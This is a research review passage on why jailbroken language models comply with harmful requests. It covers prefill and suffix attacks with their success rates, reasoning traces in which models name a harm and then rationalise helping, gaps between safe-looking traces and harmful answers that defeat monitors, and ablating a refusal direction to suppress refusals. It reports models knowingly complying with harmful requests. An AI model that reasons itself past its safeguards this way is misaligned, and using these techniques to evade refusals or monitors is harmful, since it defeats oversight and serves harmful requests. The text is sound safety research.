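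The training needed very few examples, which suggests that the model learned to use an existing ability at a new point in its answer rather than learning what harm is. That ability may not involve noticing harm in its own text, because the harmful request was still in the context and the model could have refused based only on that.

Xu and colleagues used a much larger set of 750,000 preference pairs, which rank a safe answer first, an early correction above a late one, and a late one above none. Llama 2's average rate of turning back rose from 62% to 83%, and Qwen2 7B's from 85% to 87%. They also measured attack success before and after the training:

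| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 71% → 39% | 67% → 46% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 10% → 8% | 26% → 25% |
| Prompts evolved by a search (AutoDAN) | 54% → 52% | 98% → 97% |
| Cipher (CipherChat) | 75% → 50% | 50% → 25% |

The cipher figures are all multiples of 25%, which suggests a very small test. The suffix result makes sense because suffixes are usually optimized to produce an agreeable opening, and a model that can recover from such an opening is less vulnerable to them. The AutoDAN result is more surprising. Before the training, Qwen2 7B switched to refusing in 85% of the prefilled answers, yet AutoDAN succeeded against it 98% of the time. A model that readily switches to refusing after a plain harmful request may fail to do so when the prompt contains an attack, either because the attack hides the harm or because it keeps suppressing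 refusal as the answer goes on.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to retract an answer by producing a special reset token. The software discards everything before the token, and the model starts again. On 1,033 harmful prompts without a jailbreak, unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 2B, compared with models trained on the same data without backtracking. They measured this with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, counting only the text left after a reset. Backtracking also improved safety under all four attacks they tried, including one designed to defeat it.

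After training to imitate examples of backtracking, Llama reset on only 0.2% of the harmful prompts. Preference training raised this to 49.9%, nearly ten times the comparison model's rate of unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these resets come after a safe beginning, so a reset may reflect the request more than anything wrong with the answer so far. The models almost never reset on ordinary, non-safety tasks, so they don't reset indiscriminately, but those tasks don't test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

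A later paper, *Any-Depth Alignment*, tests a Gemma 2 9B model trained with the method of Qi and colleagues. After a 500-token prefill, this model refused between 47% and 61% of the time across four sets of harmful requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The improvement is large but well short of the near-complete recovery that Qi and colleagues saw after 40 tokens.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, on average across three models. The paper attributes the method's better resistance to prefill attacks to this stronger suppression. But making harmful text less likely throughout an answer could prevent a jailbreak without the model ever producing a warning.

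### Does a warning show that the model recognizes harm?

A warning may be stock text that the model attaches to a topic or a tone. To test this, researchers can measure how often the model warns on harmless requests that sound alarming. If it warns about as often on those as on harmful requests, its warnings aren't evidence that it recognizes harm. The nearest available evidence comes from XSTest, where Llama 2 partly refused about a fifth of the safe questions. A partial refusal isn't quite the same as a warning, but the result shows that cautious wording can accompany a harmless request.

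Vicuna's late corrections may also be stock text. Its developers fine-tuned it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and there is no sign that they added specific safety data. Yet Xu and colleagues found that it was more prone than Llama 2 to delay its corrections. It may have learned from the ChatGPT conversations to end sensitive answers with a caution. This would also explain why its corrections became more frequent as the harmful text grew longer, since the end of the answer was closer. Xu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that more harmful text gives the model more evidence of its error.

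Some results suggest that jailbroken models still recognize harmful requests. Llama 2 more often began answering and then refused when the request involved severe or moderate harms, such as violence and cybercrime, than when it involved milder ones, such as insults and copyright violations. However, the more serious requests probably also contain more alarming words, and Llama 2's developers may have covered them more thoroughly in safety training.

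A warning that mentions the specific harm should be better evidence that the model recognized a harmful request than a general remark about ethics, but even a specific remark can be wrong. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to detect a bomb, with "bomb" spelled out letter by letter, the model refused and implied that the user had asked how to create explosives. It answered the same harmless question when the word was spelled normally.

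Anthropic then intervened on the model's internal state. When they suppressed the components associated with saying "bomb", the model still refused, but it declined to identify or detect particular people or groups, which had nothing to do with the request. When they suppressed the components associated with refusing, it correctly named bomb detection as the subject. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model had begun a refusal and then had to complete it with something plausible to refuse. These results are preliminary, come from a few prompts on one model, and concern refusals rather than disclaimers, but they show that a model can mention a specific harm that isn't in the request.

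A larger test should be feasible. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which the model outputs a token naming the type of violation, then goes back a chosen number of tokens. Researchers could compare that label with the content of the request and the answer, including on harmless requests about the same topics.

One could also check whether an early warning predicts a later refusal. If a warning reflects recognition of harm that also affects the rest of the answer, answers that start with one should turn into refusals more often than answers that don't. But such a correlation could arise without any recognition, because refusal wording made even the base models in Qi and colleagues' experiment refuse. Xu and colleagues used a similar effect to build their training data, appending phrases such as "However, I cannot provide" to harmful text and letting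 Llama 2 continue. Human annotators judged 98% of 200 samples to be effective corrections. A fair test would have to separate the effect of the warning's meaning from the effect of its wording, perhaps by inserting the same warning into answers to harmful and harmless requests and comparing how often the model goes on to refuse.

The absence of a warning is also weak evidence. Some jailbreak prompts tell the model to leave out disclaimers, just as the rules Wei and colleagues tested excluded the usual wording of a refusal. A model that follows such an instruction will give no warning whether or not it recognizes the harm. Even without such an instruction, a model may give no warning about harm it can recognize. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the original Gemma 2 9B almost never refused after a 500-token harmful opening, but when Zhang and colleagues added a question about whether the response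 so far was harmful, it detected the harm in at least 95% of the cases in each of the four sets. The same check raised its refusal rate on XSTest's questions from 14.0% to 20.6%, so a general tendency to say "yes" cannot account for most of those detections.

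## Reasoning traces that name the harm before the model complies

A model that ends its answer with a warning may have noticed the harm only after writing the harmful content. Reasoning models offer earlier evidence because developers train them to write a reasoning trace before the final answer. Researchers can read the full trace of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1. If a model writes in its trace that a request is illegal and then helps anyway, that remark can't be a reaction to its answer.

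### Models that argue themselves into helping

A model can name the harm in its reasoning and then comply even without an attack by the user. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made each one by further training a safer model on tasks such as mathematics and code. This training was unrelated to harmful requests, but it still acted as a jailbreak.

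Yong and Bach tested the models on 313 plain harmful requests from StrongReject, a widely used collection. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models 60% to 95% of the time. These rates include fairly mild failures, because GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 and Yong and Bach counted anything above 1 as harmful, even a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail.

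They then split each trace into sentences and had GPT-5 mark those in which the model rationalized helping. To check GPT-5, they labeled 250 traces by hand, nearly 8,300 sentences in total. By their labels, 93.9% of the traces in which GPT-5 found a rationalization contained one, and GPT-5 found a rationalization in 93.0% of the traces that contained one.

Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers came after a trace with at least one such rationalization. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also correctly written that the request was harmful or illegal. If the 85% holds for each model, then in about 17% to 51% of harmful answers, the model had both named the harm and rationalized complying. The other harmful answers mostly came without a rationalization, and Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain them. In some of those traces, the model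 may also have named the harm and then helped without justifying it.

The labeling instructions make these figures harder to interpret. The researchers told GPT-5 to mark a sentence when the model "clearly understands that the request is harmful" and still finds a reason to help. A judge that follows this definition has to assume or infer the recognition the researchers want to measure. GPT-5 apparently didn't apply the definition strictly, because if it had, close to 100% of the marked traces should have named the harm.

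When Yong and Bach asked the same models whether each request was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of the requests. But like several of the earlier self-judgment tests, this one included no harmless requests for comparison.

Yong and Bach sorted the justifications in 100 traces from five models into six kinds and counted them by hand: that the user means well, that the request is hypothetical, that helping could do some good, that a legal exception might apply, or that the purpose is educational or fictional. The first three were among the most common. In response to a request for a way to steal credit card details from a store's customers, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the store's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested this.

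Attackers use the same excuses in persuasion and role-play prompts, and the excuses work equally well there. Yong and Bach took sentences from the traces of s1.1-7B, a Qwen model that had learned to reason from 1,000 examples, and added them to the harmful requests. The combined prompts got past the refusals of the original Qwen model and of models from other developers. s1.1-7B probably learned the excuses in earlier training, because the reasoning examples contained none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

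### Noticing a risk and explaining it away

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behavior by giving several reasoning models 2,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. They divided each reasoning trace into three parts: identifying any risk, analyzing it and deciding how to respond. They used Qwen2.5 72B to judge whether the first part explicitly identified a risk, and the safety classifier Llama Guard to judge whether the final answer was harmful.

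Mao and colleagues call an unsafe answer "harm misidentification" if the model recognized no risk. They call it "self-jailbreak" if the model recognized a risk but answered anyway, whether or not the prompt contained an attack. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analyzed, and for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's.

They also sorted the self-jailbreaks by how the model overrode its judgment. The last column below combines their two sets of figures for DeepSeek-R1.

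| What happens in DeepSeek-R1's trace | Share of self-jailbreaks | Share of all unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| It decides that a warning makes answering acceptable | 57.0% | 53% |
| It reinterprets the user's motive as innocent | 40.9% | 38% |
| It gets lost in complex or contradictory instructions | 2.1% | 2% |
| It never notices the risk | – | 6% |

The four other models in this breakdown had similar proportions, with warnings in 58% to 59% of self-jailbreaks and innocent motives in 37% to 39%.

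A decision to answer with a warning is the best evidence of knowing compliance, because the model still treats the request as harmful when it decides to help. Cases where the model assumes an innocent motive are harder to classify, because its stated view of the request changes once it decides, for example, that the user must be a student. Its answer could count as knowing compliance, since it had already identified the harm, or as a mistake it reasoned itself into, since it no longer recognized the harm when it answered. If only warnings count as knowing compliance, the share for DeepSeek-R1 is 53% instead of 94%.

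A jailbreak prompt may also supply an innocent explanation for the request. The model then accepts the attacker's excuse instead of inventing its own. This looks more like an attack that succeeded in hiding the harm, although the model recognized the harm at first.

The automatic classifications agreed fairly well with those of two human experts, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. Most disagreements were about whether a trace showed an innocent motive or faulty logic, which hardly affects the share of failures in which the model first noticed a risk. The lack of harmless prompts is again a bigger problem, because without them we can't tell how often the models mention risks even when a request is harmless.

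Mao and colleagues used their categories to design a training method. They kept the model's own statement of the risk, rewrote only the reasoning that came after it, and trained the model on the result. The success rate of WildJailbreak prompts against Qwen3 32B fell from 35.2% to 3.2%. This suggests that the model's initial recognition was good enough to use in training, but the evidence is weak because another training method that didn't single out the later reasoning lowered the rate to 7.3%.

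### Counting individual sentences

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reasoning traces sentence by sentence, and its results are less striking. It uses 1,018 traces from OpenThinker-7B, QwQ-32B and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. An earlier project had classified all the traces as harmful or partly harmful. The prompts included plain harmful requests and attacks.

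Kakkar and colleagues defined 16 labels for what a sentence does in the trace. Eight people first labeled 691 sentences, in two groups, and agreed well beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled all 56,931 sentences, using some of the human labels as examples. These are the labels that bear most directly on whether the model recognized harm:

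| What the sentence does | Average number per trace |
|---|---|
| Notes a risk without settling what to do about it | 2.87 |
| Gives the user an innocent motive that justifies helping | 0.77 |
| Weighs the ethics without reaching a decision | 0.74 |
| Adds a warning while providing harmful content | 0.67 |
| Recasts the request as acceptable, for example as fiction | 0.65 |
| Refers to a law, rule or policy | 0.52 |
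| Recognizes the need to refuse and overrides it | 0.29 |

The last row describes the plainest form of knowing compliance. The collection contains only 296 such sentences, while the average trace contains about 22 sentences that supply harmful knowledge.

Kakkar and colleagues also looked at the five sentences before a trace first began carrying out the harmful task. In 70% of the traces that reached this point, none of those sentences expressed caution or justified helping. They conclude that harmful content often begins without any such step shortly before it.

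This result and Mao and colleagues' finding that most unsafe answers followed a noticed risk could both hold for the same traces, though they seem to conflict. The average trace has 56 sentences, so a model may mention that something is illegal ten sentences before it starts to help, or only afterward. In either case, the mention would fall outside the window. The averages in the table don't settle whether the results conflict, since a few cautious traces could contain many of the sentences that note a risk.

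A sentence's label also depends on what follows it. A remark that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety", the warning in the fourth row, if it goes on to help. This makes sense for studying how harm develops in a trace, but it isn't a good way to count how often models recognize harm, because the same words may express the same recognition in both cases. The boundaries between labels are also unclear. Even with examples to follow, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as Claude for only about 70% of the sentences.

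### How definitions change the counts

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) count a sentence as safety-aware only if the model recognizes the harmful intent in it and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. A sentence in which the model acknowledges the harm but continues toward helping doesn't count, so their definition of awareness rules out knowing compliance.

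On StrongReject, 49.8% of the reasoning traces from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs contained a safety-aware sentence. Yong and Bach tested what appears to be the same model on the same requests, and it labeled at least 95% of them unsafe when asked. The measured rate of recognition therefore depends on whether researchers check if the model raises safety concerns unprompted or ask it for a verdict.

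Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) use another set of categories in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They were training smaller models on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and wanted to know why even its safe answers did little to make those models safer. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and used OpenAI's o3 to search the responses for risky patterns. One pattern is a lack of safety awareness, in which the trace shows no recognition of the harm. In "strong vacillation", the model acknowledges the harm but hesitates over whether to comply. In "weak vacillation", it rejects the request itself but hesitates over harmless-looking parts of the prompt, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. The model may also include harmful details in its reasoning, or conclude that it should refuse and then give a harmful answer.

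To see how much the definitions matter, consider a trace in which the model writes that a request is illegal, supposes that the user is a novelist, and then gives the harmful help. Each group would classify it differently:

| Researchers | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | Self-jailbreaking, with the harm recognized |
| Mao and colleagues | A noticed risk that the model overrode by reinterpreting the user's motive |
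| Kakkar and colleagues | One sentence that notes a risk and another that justifies helping |
| Zhang and colleagues | Strong vacillation |
| Zhou and colleagues | No safety-aware sentence |

The first four classifications all record that the model noticed the harm, but the last does not distinguish this trace from one in which the harm never came up.

The narrow definition helps identify failures in which the model recognizes the harm, starts to act on that recognition and still gives a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues report how often the trace and the answer disagree, but that figure also includes unsafe traces followed by safe answers. Their separate rates for traces and answers give a minimum for harmful answers that follow safety-aware traces. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 65.8% of the traces contained a safety-aware sentence, but only 61.0%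 of the answers were safe. So at least 4.8% of its responses combined a safety-aware trace with a harmful answer, which is about one in eight of its harmful answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had no such cases on these requests, since all of its answers were safe.

The opposite mismatch was common when Zhou and colleagues used a prefill attack on the trace instead of the answer. Only 52.1% of the traces from a Gemma 4 model contained a safety-aware sentence, but 97.4% of its answers were safe, so at least 45% of its responses had a safe answer and no such sentence in the trace. The model may have recognized the harm without putting it into words, or recognized it only when the final answer began, much as models in the earlier prefill experiments recovered their refusals once researchers inserted the tokens that normally open a reply. Either way, a trace that doesn't mention harm is poor evidence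 that the model can't recognize it.

In weak vacillation, the model recognizes the harm in one part of the prompt but takes another part at face value. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in 33% of DeepSeek-R1's responses. After they removed the responses that an automatic safety filter considered unsafe, the pattern appeared in 66% of the rest, so the filter mostly missed it. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on filtered responses, attacks succeeded 45% of the time. Removing the other risky patterns from the training data made no difference, but removing weak vacillation as well reduced the rate to 21%. A model that clearly rejects a harmful request may therefore still accept the framing around it.

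The training results from Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a failure to mention harm matters more than the figures from Mao and colleagues imply. PAIR, the attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 63% of the time on average against four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary safe responses. The average fell to 26% when the training responses were produced with a prompt that made DeepSeek-R1 consider safety explicitly, and to 13% when the prompt also told it not to waver or contradict its own reasoning. Most of the improvement came with the first change, which was meant to address missing awareness. However, the first prompt may also have made the responses more decisive, and PAIR's rewritten requests may hide harm better than the prompts in WildJailbreak do.

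### Does the trace reflect how the model reached its answer?

All these counts depend on what the model writes. A remark about harm in a trace may be stock text, as a warning may be, and the model may act on information it never writes down. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

One way to test whether the excuses matter is to stop the model from writing any. Mao and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak with reasoning switched on and off:

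| Model | Harmful answers without reasoning | Harmful answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Reasoning made all three models less safe, which fits the idea that it lets them make excuses for complying. But without reasoning, they still gave 74% to 91% as many harmful answers as they did with it. Unless the models failed on very different prompts in the two settings, they would probably have complied with most of the requests they made excuses for even without reasoning.

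An excuse doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B, its rate of harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. But about 37% of its safe answers followed a trace in which GPT-5 identified an excuse. In one case, the model considered treating a request for a computer virus as a question about history, then noted that the user had asked for instructions and refused. The extra training seems to have affected what the model does after producing an excuse more than whether it produces one.

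### What happens inside the model when it makes an excuse

Yong and Bach also measured the effect of excuses on s1.1-7B's hidden states. They computed two directions from the original Qwen model, using a pair of opposing system prompts for each. For the compliance direction, they instructed the model either to help with everything or to refuse everything. For the "perceived harmfulness" direction, they instructed it to classify every request as unsafe or every request as safe. For each pair, they averaged the hidden states over the model's responses under each prompt and subtracted one average from the other. The two directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

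They then measured, in 102 cases, how far the excuse moved the hidden states along these directions. As a control, they generated new sentences from the point just before the excuse until GPT-5 no longer detected a rationalization.

| | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six kinds of excuse lowered perceived harmfulness and raised compliance. Assuming good intentions lowered perceived harmfulness the most, by 4.1, and treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance the most, by 4.4. On this evidence, a model's recognition of harm seems to weaken as it reasons its way to excusing a request, so it is not only complying in spite of that recognition.

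But the measurement comes from the last token of the excuse, and a sentence about a curious student describes something innocent. The hidden states at that token may reflect this meaning even if the model hasn't changed its assessment of the request. The replacement sentences control for the earlier context but not for this, because their meaning differs from the excuse's. The excuse also can't alter the earlier hidden states at the request, so any sign of harm there is still available when the model writes its answer.

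The absolute level of perceived harmfulness is even harder to interpret. When Yong and Bach measured it at the end of the request, the model appeared to perceive the harmful requests as safe. The same requests appeared clearly unsafe when they computed the direction from prompt tokens instead of response tokens. In the trace they examined, perceived harmfulness dropped after an excuse with both versions of the direction, so the change is more trustworthy than the level.

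Without steering, about 90% of the model's answers after an excuse contained at least an outline of the harmful task. When Yong and Bach added the perceived harmfulness direction right after the excuse, the model refused more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. So the model can still refuse after it has excused the request. But this doesn't prove that the excuse worked by lowering the model's assessment of harm. The direction was derived from calling requests unsafe, so adding it might also make refusals more likely simply by favoring the words used in them.

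### When the trace looks safe and the answer is harmful

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared traces with answers for seven reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. Depending on the model and dataset, 3% to 12% of samples had a safe-looking trace but a harmful answer. They call these traces unfaithful. Unfaithful traces would include those in which the model writes about avoiding harm and then causes it, but also those too vague to show what the model is about to do. The figure therefore measures how misleading traces can be for a monitor, and only indirectly how often models ignore harm they have recognized.

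They also tested whether hidden states predict a harmful answer better than the text of the trace does. Other language models predicted from the traces whether the answer would be harmful, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.88. Probes on the hidden states averaged 0.925 when they combined information from all tokens by keeping the strongest activations, but 0.72 when they used only the last token, so their advantage depends heavily on how one reads the hidden states. The comparison may also favor the probes, because they used the prompt as well as the trace, while the other models apparently saw only the trace.

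The difficult cases are those where the trace looks safe but the answer is harmful. With the cutoff set to allow 5% false alarms, the probes caught roughly 40% of them. In these cases, the hidden states contained a sign of the coming harm that a reader of the trace would probably miss.

Such a sign may not amount to harm recognition in the sense that matters for jailbreaks. One set of probes was trained on examples in which the model had to say whether a text was harmful, so the probes should detect harmfulness as a topic. Their scores tended to stay high when the model went on to answer harmfully and to drop at the start of the trace when it went on to answer safely. If recognizing harm simply led to refusal, one might expect the reverse. The probes may be detecting harmful content that the model is preparing or has already written in its trace. This would show that a jailbroken model represents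 what it is producing as harmful, but not that it treats this as a reason to refuse.

The predictions also improved steadily as the probes saw more of the trace. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the same method to predict errors in mathematics, the first 5% of the trace was nearly enough. So a model's compliance with a harmful request may not be settled when it starts to reason, and an early statement that the request is harmful is a weak predictor of whether the model will comply.

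In a related result, Zhou and colleagues found that the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests in the deeper layers of three models were much further apart at the start of the final answer than at the start of the trace. They attribute this to training that rewards safe answers and ignores the reasoning before them. The larger separation could also reflect an upcoming refusal, so weak separation at the start of the trace doesn't show that the model has failed to recognize the harm.

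Editing the trace would test its influence more directly. Yong and Bach replaced excuses with other sentences to compare the effects on hidden states. Researchers could let the model continue from both versions to see whether it still helps without the excuse. They could also delete the sentence that names the harm. If the model then gave harmful answers more often, that sentence must have been preventing some of them.

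## Separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal

Several results so far could reflect either recognition of harm or an upcoming refusal, because the two usually occur together in ordinary use. To find out whether a jailbroken model still recognizes harm, researchers need a signal for harmfulness that doesn't just track refusal.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its hidden states at every layer $l$ and every template token $i$ after the instruction. At each of these places they subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

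$$r_i^{l} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h_i^{l}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h_i^{l}(x)$$

This produced one candidate direction for every combination of layer and token. They tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behavior least.

They then intervened in two ways. To induce refusal, they added $r$ to the hidden states of all tokens at the layer it came from. To prevent refusal, they removed the direction from every token at every layer:

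$$h' = h - (\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. For example, if $\hat{r}$ were $(1, 0)$, a hidden state of $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions without any intervention. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse even harmless instructions. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it hadn't simply damaged them.

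Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the direction is unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harm and refusal, and comparing them can't show which one the direction represents. The interventions can't show this either. Removing the direction should stop refusals and adding it should cause them if the direction means "refuse", but also if it means "harmful" and the model refuses whatever it marks as harmful.

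The wording of the induced refusals is weak evidence of whether the model judged a request harmful. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and called yoga potentially harmful. It may have processed the question as dangerous, or it may have started to refuse and then added a plausible reason, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it misdescribed a question about detecting bombs.

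This ambiguity makes jailbreak results hard to interpret. Arditi and colleagues found an adversarial suffix for Qwen 1.8B that reduced activation along the refusal direction at the last token to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The suffix hid the harm from the model if the direction represents harmfulness, but may only have stopped the refusal if the direction represents refusal. The experiment tested one suffix on one model, but a larger experiment would have the same ambiguity.

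### Reading the model before and after the template

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm from refusal by comparing the last token of the request with the last template token, just before the answer. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Their starting point was that these models refused harmful AdvBench requests less often when the template tokens after the request were missing:

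| Model | Refusal rate with the template tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

All three models still refused most requests without the template tokens, so Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that models may not form a refusal signal until they process these tokens is too strong. A model without the template may also continue the user's text instead of replying to it. Llama 2, for example, responded to a request for a tutorial on manipulating people with what reads like the opening of an article about magic tricks. Still, the drop in refusals suggests that the template tokens contribute to refusal, and it fits the earlier finding that inserting such tokens into a harmful answer can make a model refuse.

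Next, Zhao and colleagues asked what the hidden states have in common at each position. They sorted requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The average hidden states of two groups, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, served as reference points. They gave every other hidden state a score:

$$s^{l}(h^{l}) = \cos\!\big(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\!\big(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{accepted harmless}}\big)$$

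A positive score means the hidden state is closer to the refused harmful requests than to the accepted harmless ones, and a negative score means the reverse.

The other two groups, harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses, can show whether hidden states at a position cluster by harmfulness or by refusal. If they cluster by harmfulness, the accepted harmful requests should score above zero and the refused harmless requests below zero. If they cluster by refusal, the signs should be reversed.

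As an invented example, suppose hidden states consist of two numbers and the reference points are $(1, 0)$ for refused harmful requests and $(0, 1)$ for accepted harmless ones. The model accepts a harmful request whose state is $(4, 3)$ at the end of the request. Its cosines with the two reference points are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is $+0.2$ and the request groups with the harmful ones. At the last template token the state is $(3, 4)$, which reverses the cosines and makes the score $-0.2$. The request now groups with the accepted ones. (In the real experiment, each position and layer has its own reference points.)

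On average, in all three models, harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful reference point at the end of the request, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. Just before the answer, each group was closer to the opposite point. This switch was visible from early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before the end of the request and all the template tokens after it. The last token of the request was the only one where both groups clustered by harmfulness in all three models.

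The refused harmless requests and some of the accepted ones came from XSTest, so the two groups may be close at the end of the request partly because the same people wrote questions for both in the same style. But shared style can't explain why the refused requests move to the other side just before the answer.

Individual requests also varied in ways the averages don't show. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the score over all layers of Llama 2, many but not all of the accepted harmful requests still scored as harmful at the end of the request. Their results for jailbreak prompts varied with the type of attack.

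### Two directions that both cause refusals

From the same hidden states, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the answer:

$$v^{l}_{\text{harmful}} = \mu^{l,\,\text{end of request}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{l,\,\text{end of request}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

$$v^{l}_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{l,\,\text{last template token}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{l,\,\text{last template token}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

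In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden states of new requests averaged 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for requests it accepted.

Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues speculate that models base refusals on the harm signal but that it isn't always enough. Because both directions caused refusals, this experiment, like the one by Arditi and colleagues, can't show whether a direction makes the model treat a request as harmful or just makes it refuse.

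### A task in which harm and refusal call for different words

Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion task" to separate the two effects. They put a request into a sentence about what the user wants, then asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

Normally, recognizing harm and refusing produce the same kind of reply. Here they pull in opposite directions. A model that considers the request harmful should answer "Certainly", a word that usually begins a helpful reply. A simple push toward refusing should favor "No". The results for Qwen2 were as follows:

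| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract the refusal direction | Tends to become "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the refusal direction | Doesn't change to "No" |

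The two directions have different effects, and the harmfulness direction influences whether the model judges a request harmful. If that direction only encouraged refusal, adding it should have kept the answer at "No". If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have changed "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from a harmful request should have changed "Certainly" to "No". Results for Llama 3 were similar.

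The comparison has a flaw, which Zhao and colleagues describe in an appendix. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but they added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the last template tokens, just before the model chooses its first word. A push toward "No" there could hide any effect the refusal direction has on the model's verdict.

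They steered the whole input because applying the refusal direction to the request alone had very little effect. In some ways, this failed attempt is better evidence than the main experiment. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it to the request should have changed the verdict, as adding the harmfulness direction did. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a direction computed at a template token may have no effect on the tokens of a request.

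Zhao and colleagues make a fairer comparison in another appendix. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several token positions, then applied each direction to the same tokens before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the end of the request changed "No" to "Certainly" most effectively. This supports their claim that the end of the request is the best place to read harmfulness.

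The task also depends on its wording. The models sometimes ignored the question and answered the request instead, so Zhao and colleagues used different wordings for different models. They attribute these failures to the models' weak instruction-following and expect larger models to have less trouble, but they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

More importantly, the task measures the model's verdict when someone asks for one. Chen and colleagues' study of agents shows that a direction can control a stated verdict but have little influence on what a model does. The harmfulness direction caused refusals in Llama 3, which suggests that the same signal can affect its behavior. This doesn't show that Llama 3 relies on the signal when it refuses an ordinary harmful request.

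### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

A cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weaker evidence that the two are separate than it seems, because both directions come from much the same contrast between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts. The directions are taken at different positions, and a model may represent the same information along different directions at different positions or layers.

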